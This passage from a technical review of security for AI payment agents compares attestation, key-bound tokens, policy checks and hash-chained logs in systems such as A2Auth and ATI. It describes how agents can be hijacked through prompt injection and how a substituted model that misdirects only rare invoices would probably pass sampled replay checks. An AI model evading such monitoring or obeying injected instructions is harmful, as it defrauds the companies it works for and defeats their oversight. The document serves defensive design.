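| Behavioural verifiability and interaction auditability | 6 |
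| None | 0 |

These counts come from analysing the design, not from testing it with parts switched off, and the paper is inconsistent about them. In one place it lists disputes over which agent caused a failure as open without behavioural verifiability, and in another as resolved without it. The count of zero also overstates the protection, because two of the twelve attacks are forms of prompt injection, which A2Auth doesn't block. Its records only help an investigator trace those attacks afterwards.

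Zhou argues that a TEE is not enough, because an attested agent can pick up a new tool through MCP while its program, and therefore its measurement, stays the same. Zhou also argues that a TEE on its own keeps no record of what several agents told one another. The first argument is right for an agent that loads tools freely, but an attested program can refuse any tool outside a fixed list. The second is stronger, because a log inside the company's protected machine can't record what happens at its accounting firm.

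A2Auth detected all seven attacks that Zhou ran on a live chain of five agents using Claude models. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs and added about 10 milliseconds to a 60-second job. Nine other tests only checked that the algorithms reject constructed examples.

Instead of hardware attestation, A2Auth replays some of the agent's inputs through the declared model and compares the answers. If a substituted model passes *n* random checks, Zhou can say with 99% confidence that it fails the comparison on at most this share of inputs:

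ε = 1 − 0.01<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 200 checks, ε is 2.3%. That many checks would reveal a careless substitution but probably not an attacker who steals only occasionally. A model that misdirects one invoice in 1,000 would have about an 82% chance (0.999<sup>200</sup>) of passing 200 random checks.

### One payment through a full stack

The arrangement below combines parts of these systems with the standards described earlier. Nobody has published a test of the full arrangement. The company wants to pay Lindqvist Paper €1,200.

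1. At 11:00 the protected machine starts. The processor measures the agent's program, the enforcement point and the company's rules. The enforcement point generates a key pair in protected memory.
2. The bank's authorization server checks the attestation report and issues a five-minute token tied to that key.
3. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment. It has neither the token nor the key.
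4. The enforcement point compares the supplier, account and amount with the company's records, and approves.
5. It builds the payment request from the values it has just checked, signs the body and adds a DPoP proof.
6. The payments interface checks the token, the proof and the signature, applies its own €5,000 limit and pays.
7. The enforcement point and the bank each record the payment.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a "credential wallet" that, like step 3, keeps credentials away from the agent. The wallet runs as a separate process, and the language model never has access to a private key.

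Each log entry contains a hash of the one before it:

```
entry = time, agent, owner, rule version, measurement,
        SHA-256(invoice), SHA-256(request), decision
link  = SHA-256(previous link || entry)
```

Changing an old entry in ATI's log breaks every later link, but deleting the newest entries can go undetected because nothing records how long the chain should be. The enforcement point could include its latest link in each signed request, so that a shortened log would no longer match the bank's records.

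An altered program fails at step 2. The forged €4,800 invoice from earlier fails at step 4 because the account number doesn't match. A stolen token fails at step 6 because the thief can't sign.

### Why the order matters

The same components give much less protection in a different arrangement.

| Arrangement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The token arrives before attestation | An altered program gets a working token |
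| The agent holds the token and the key | A hijacked agent pays without going through the check |
| The policy check runs on an ordinary server | An intruder replaces it with a program that approves everything |
| The signature leaves out the body | An intruder changes the payee after approval |
| The log entry comes only after the payment | A crash leaves a payment with no record |

A company can easily overlook an unattested policy check, because the attestation report still shows no problem. Suppose the company attests the agent but runs the check on an ordinary server. An intruder on that server switches the check off, and a misled agent then sends €4,800 to the attacker. The bank receives a valid token, a valid proof and a genuine report on an unaltered agent. To prevent this, the company has to attest the enforcement point as well, and the bank has to tie the token to the enforcement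 point's key.

An approved payment is also vulnerable to tampering on its way to the bank, because an ordinary DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request. After the check, the enforcement point therefore has to sign a request body containing the values it approved.

If the bank can't verify signed request bodies, a token that names the payee's account and the amount gives the same protection. The policy check then has to come before the token request, or the agent could obtain a token that names the attacker's account.

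The parts also need a rule for what happens when one of them fails. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), requires gateways for highly capable agents to block requests if the gateway fails. The agent then stops or hands over to a person. If a failed gateway let requests through, an attacker could remove the protection by crashing it.

### What still gets through

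The three protections together don't stop an action that is permitted but wrong. Lindqvist's €900 invoice for consulting that nobody ordered still passes every step, and the log records the payment accurately. Nguyen and Husain found the same problem with private data from two offices. A request that builds an improper profile of someone looks exactly like a legitimate task that needs data from both offices, so ATI allows both requests and flags both for review. Someone then has to check all the legitimate requests too.

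The policy itself can be mistaken. The sample rule for the invoice agent in the Coalition for Secure AI's guide allows a payment if the agent and the user have the right roles, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. It doesn't check the account number, so the forged Lindqvist invoice would pass unless the risk score was 70 or higher. Attestation wouldn't help, since it would prove to the bank that the flawed rule was in force and that nobody had tampered with it.

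ATI limits each certificate authority to its own organization, so an intruder who compromises the accounting firm's authority can't issue certificates in the invoice company's name. Within the accounting firm, though, the same authority certifies agents and states which model, tools and prompt are approved, and its key also signs the log. Stealing that key would therefore defeat identity, attestation and the log, leaving only the receiving organization's rules to stop the intruder. Using separate keys for these jobs, kept by different people, would reduce the damage.

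An attacker can exploit a chain of agents that crosses organizations with different rules. Suppose the invoice agent passes Lindqvist's payments to the accounting firm's agent. The company requires the owner's signature for a new account number, but the accounting firm accepts a confirmation by email. An attacker who fools the accounting firm gets paid, although both agents followed their own rules. The company can prevent this by limiting the authority it passes on to payments into a specified account number, and having the bank enforce that limit.

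Spending limits can fail across a chain too. Subramanian and Sengupta give the example of a coordinating agent that has a $5,000 holiday budget and grants $1,500 of it to a flight agent. Services check that each grant is narrower than the one it came from. If the coordinator gave $1,500 to each of its four helpers, every grant would pass that check, but together they would allow $6,000 of spending, so someone has to keep a shared total.

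Withdrawing authority across a chain is harder still, because a service that validates tokens offline isn't notified. Subramanian and Sengupta think an online check is usually worth the extra delay. When a request moved on to another organization, ATI's simulation checked only that the partner was still trusted and applied the rules on each database call. It didn't attest the agents further along. Zhou proves that if nobody can verify one agent in the middle of a chain, nobody can trace the later agents' outputs back to a legitimate start, even if those agents worked correctly.

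### What the combination costs

Delay is a minor problem for payments. In separate tests, ATI's entry checks took 0.15 milliseconds, Omega's rules 40 milliseconds and A2Auth's log entry 1.3 milliseconds. These add up to about 41 milliseconds, or 2.5% of one of Omega's 1.67-second model calls, although the figures come from different machines. Attesting Omega's platform, model and agent took 25.5 seconds, but the machine can reuse most of that work. Running on confidential hardware adds more delay. Each agent step took 36% longer on average in Omega than in ordinary containers.

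Replaying model answers can be expensive. Checking every answer this way at least doubles the computing bill, so Zhou recommends sampling for most uses.

Upkeep is the larger burden. Agentic JWT requires a new registration whenever a prompt, tool or setting changes. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls that negligible because each takes less than 100 microseconds. But Zhou also requires a person or organization to reauthorize every change. If each reauthorization takes five minutes, that adds up to about 43 hours a year for one agent. Zhou suggests approving whole ranges of tool versions, which saves time but lets in updates nobody has reviewed.

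Small operators may not be able to use Agentic JWT at all, because it needs support from the agent's developer, the authorization server and the service the agent calls. A small company can't make its bank adopt it. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests giving unknown agents restricted or read-only access, which is sensible for the service but would keep a new company's agent from paying bills.

A2Auth would also put companies that choose cheaper models at a disadvantage, because it lowers the trust level of agents whose answers can't be reproduced. Zhou would keep the least consistent models out of the middle of a chain. On a scale from 0 to 1 for giving the same answer twice, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.225 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Part of the gap may come from the hosting, since Zhou reached all the models through a service that passes requests to different providers,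 but the low scores would still count against the cheaper models.

### When one or two layers are enough

The gain from another layer of protection depends on how much an attacker could take. Suppose attestation costs a company €1,500 a year in staff time and cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 5% to 2%. That reduction is worth far less for an agent that orders up to €200 of office supplies a month from a single shop than for the invoice agent, which could lose €40,000 a week for four weeks before anyone noticed.

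| Agent | Largest loss | Expected saving per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | €2,400 | €72 | €1,500 |
| Invoices | €160,000 | €4,800 | €1,500 |

The percentages are invented, but attestation would have to be almost free to make sense for the office supplies. A spending limit at the shop and a key-bound token would be enough.

The Coalition for Secure AI's guide scales its controls in a similar way. An agent that answers common questions from public data needs a narrow, short-lived credential, registration and basic logging. An agent with read-only access to sensitive data needs an attested environment and credentials limited to one task at a time. Only agents that combine high capability with high risk, such as those that handle money, run production systems or process personal data, need the full set of controls, including human approval.

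A company can also choose a layer based on how its agent could do harm. If the agent reads strangers' emails but can only save draft replies, the company can review the drafts and do without attestation. If the agent never reads outside text but holds a token for the customer database, binding that token to a key matters more than a semantic policy check. A new tool can make either choice unsafe, so the company should review its choice whenever the agent's tools change.
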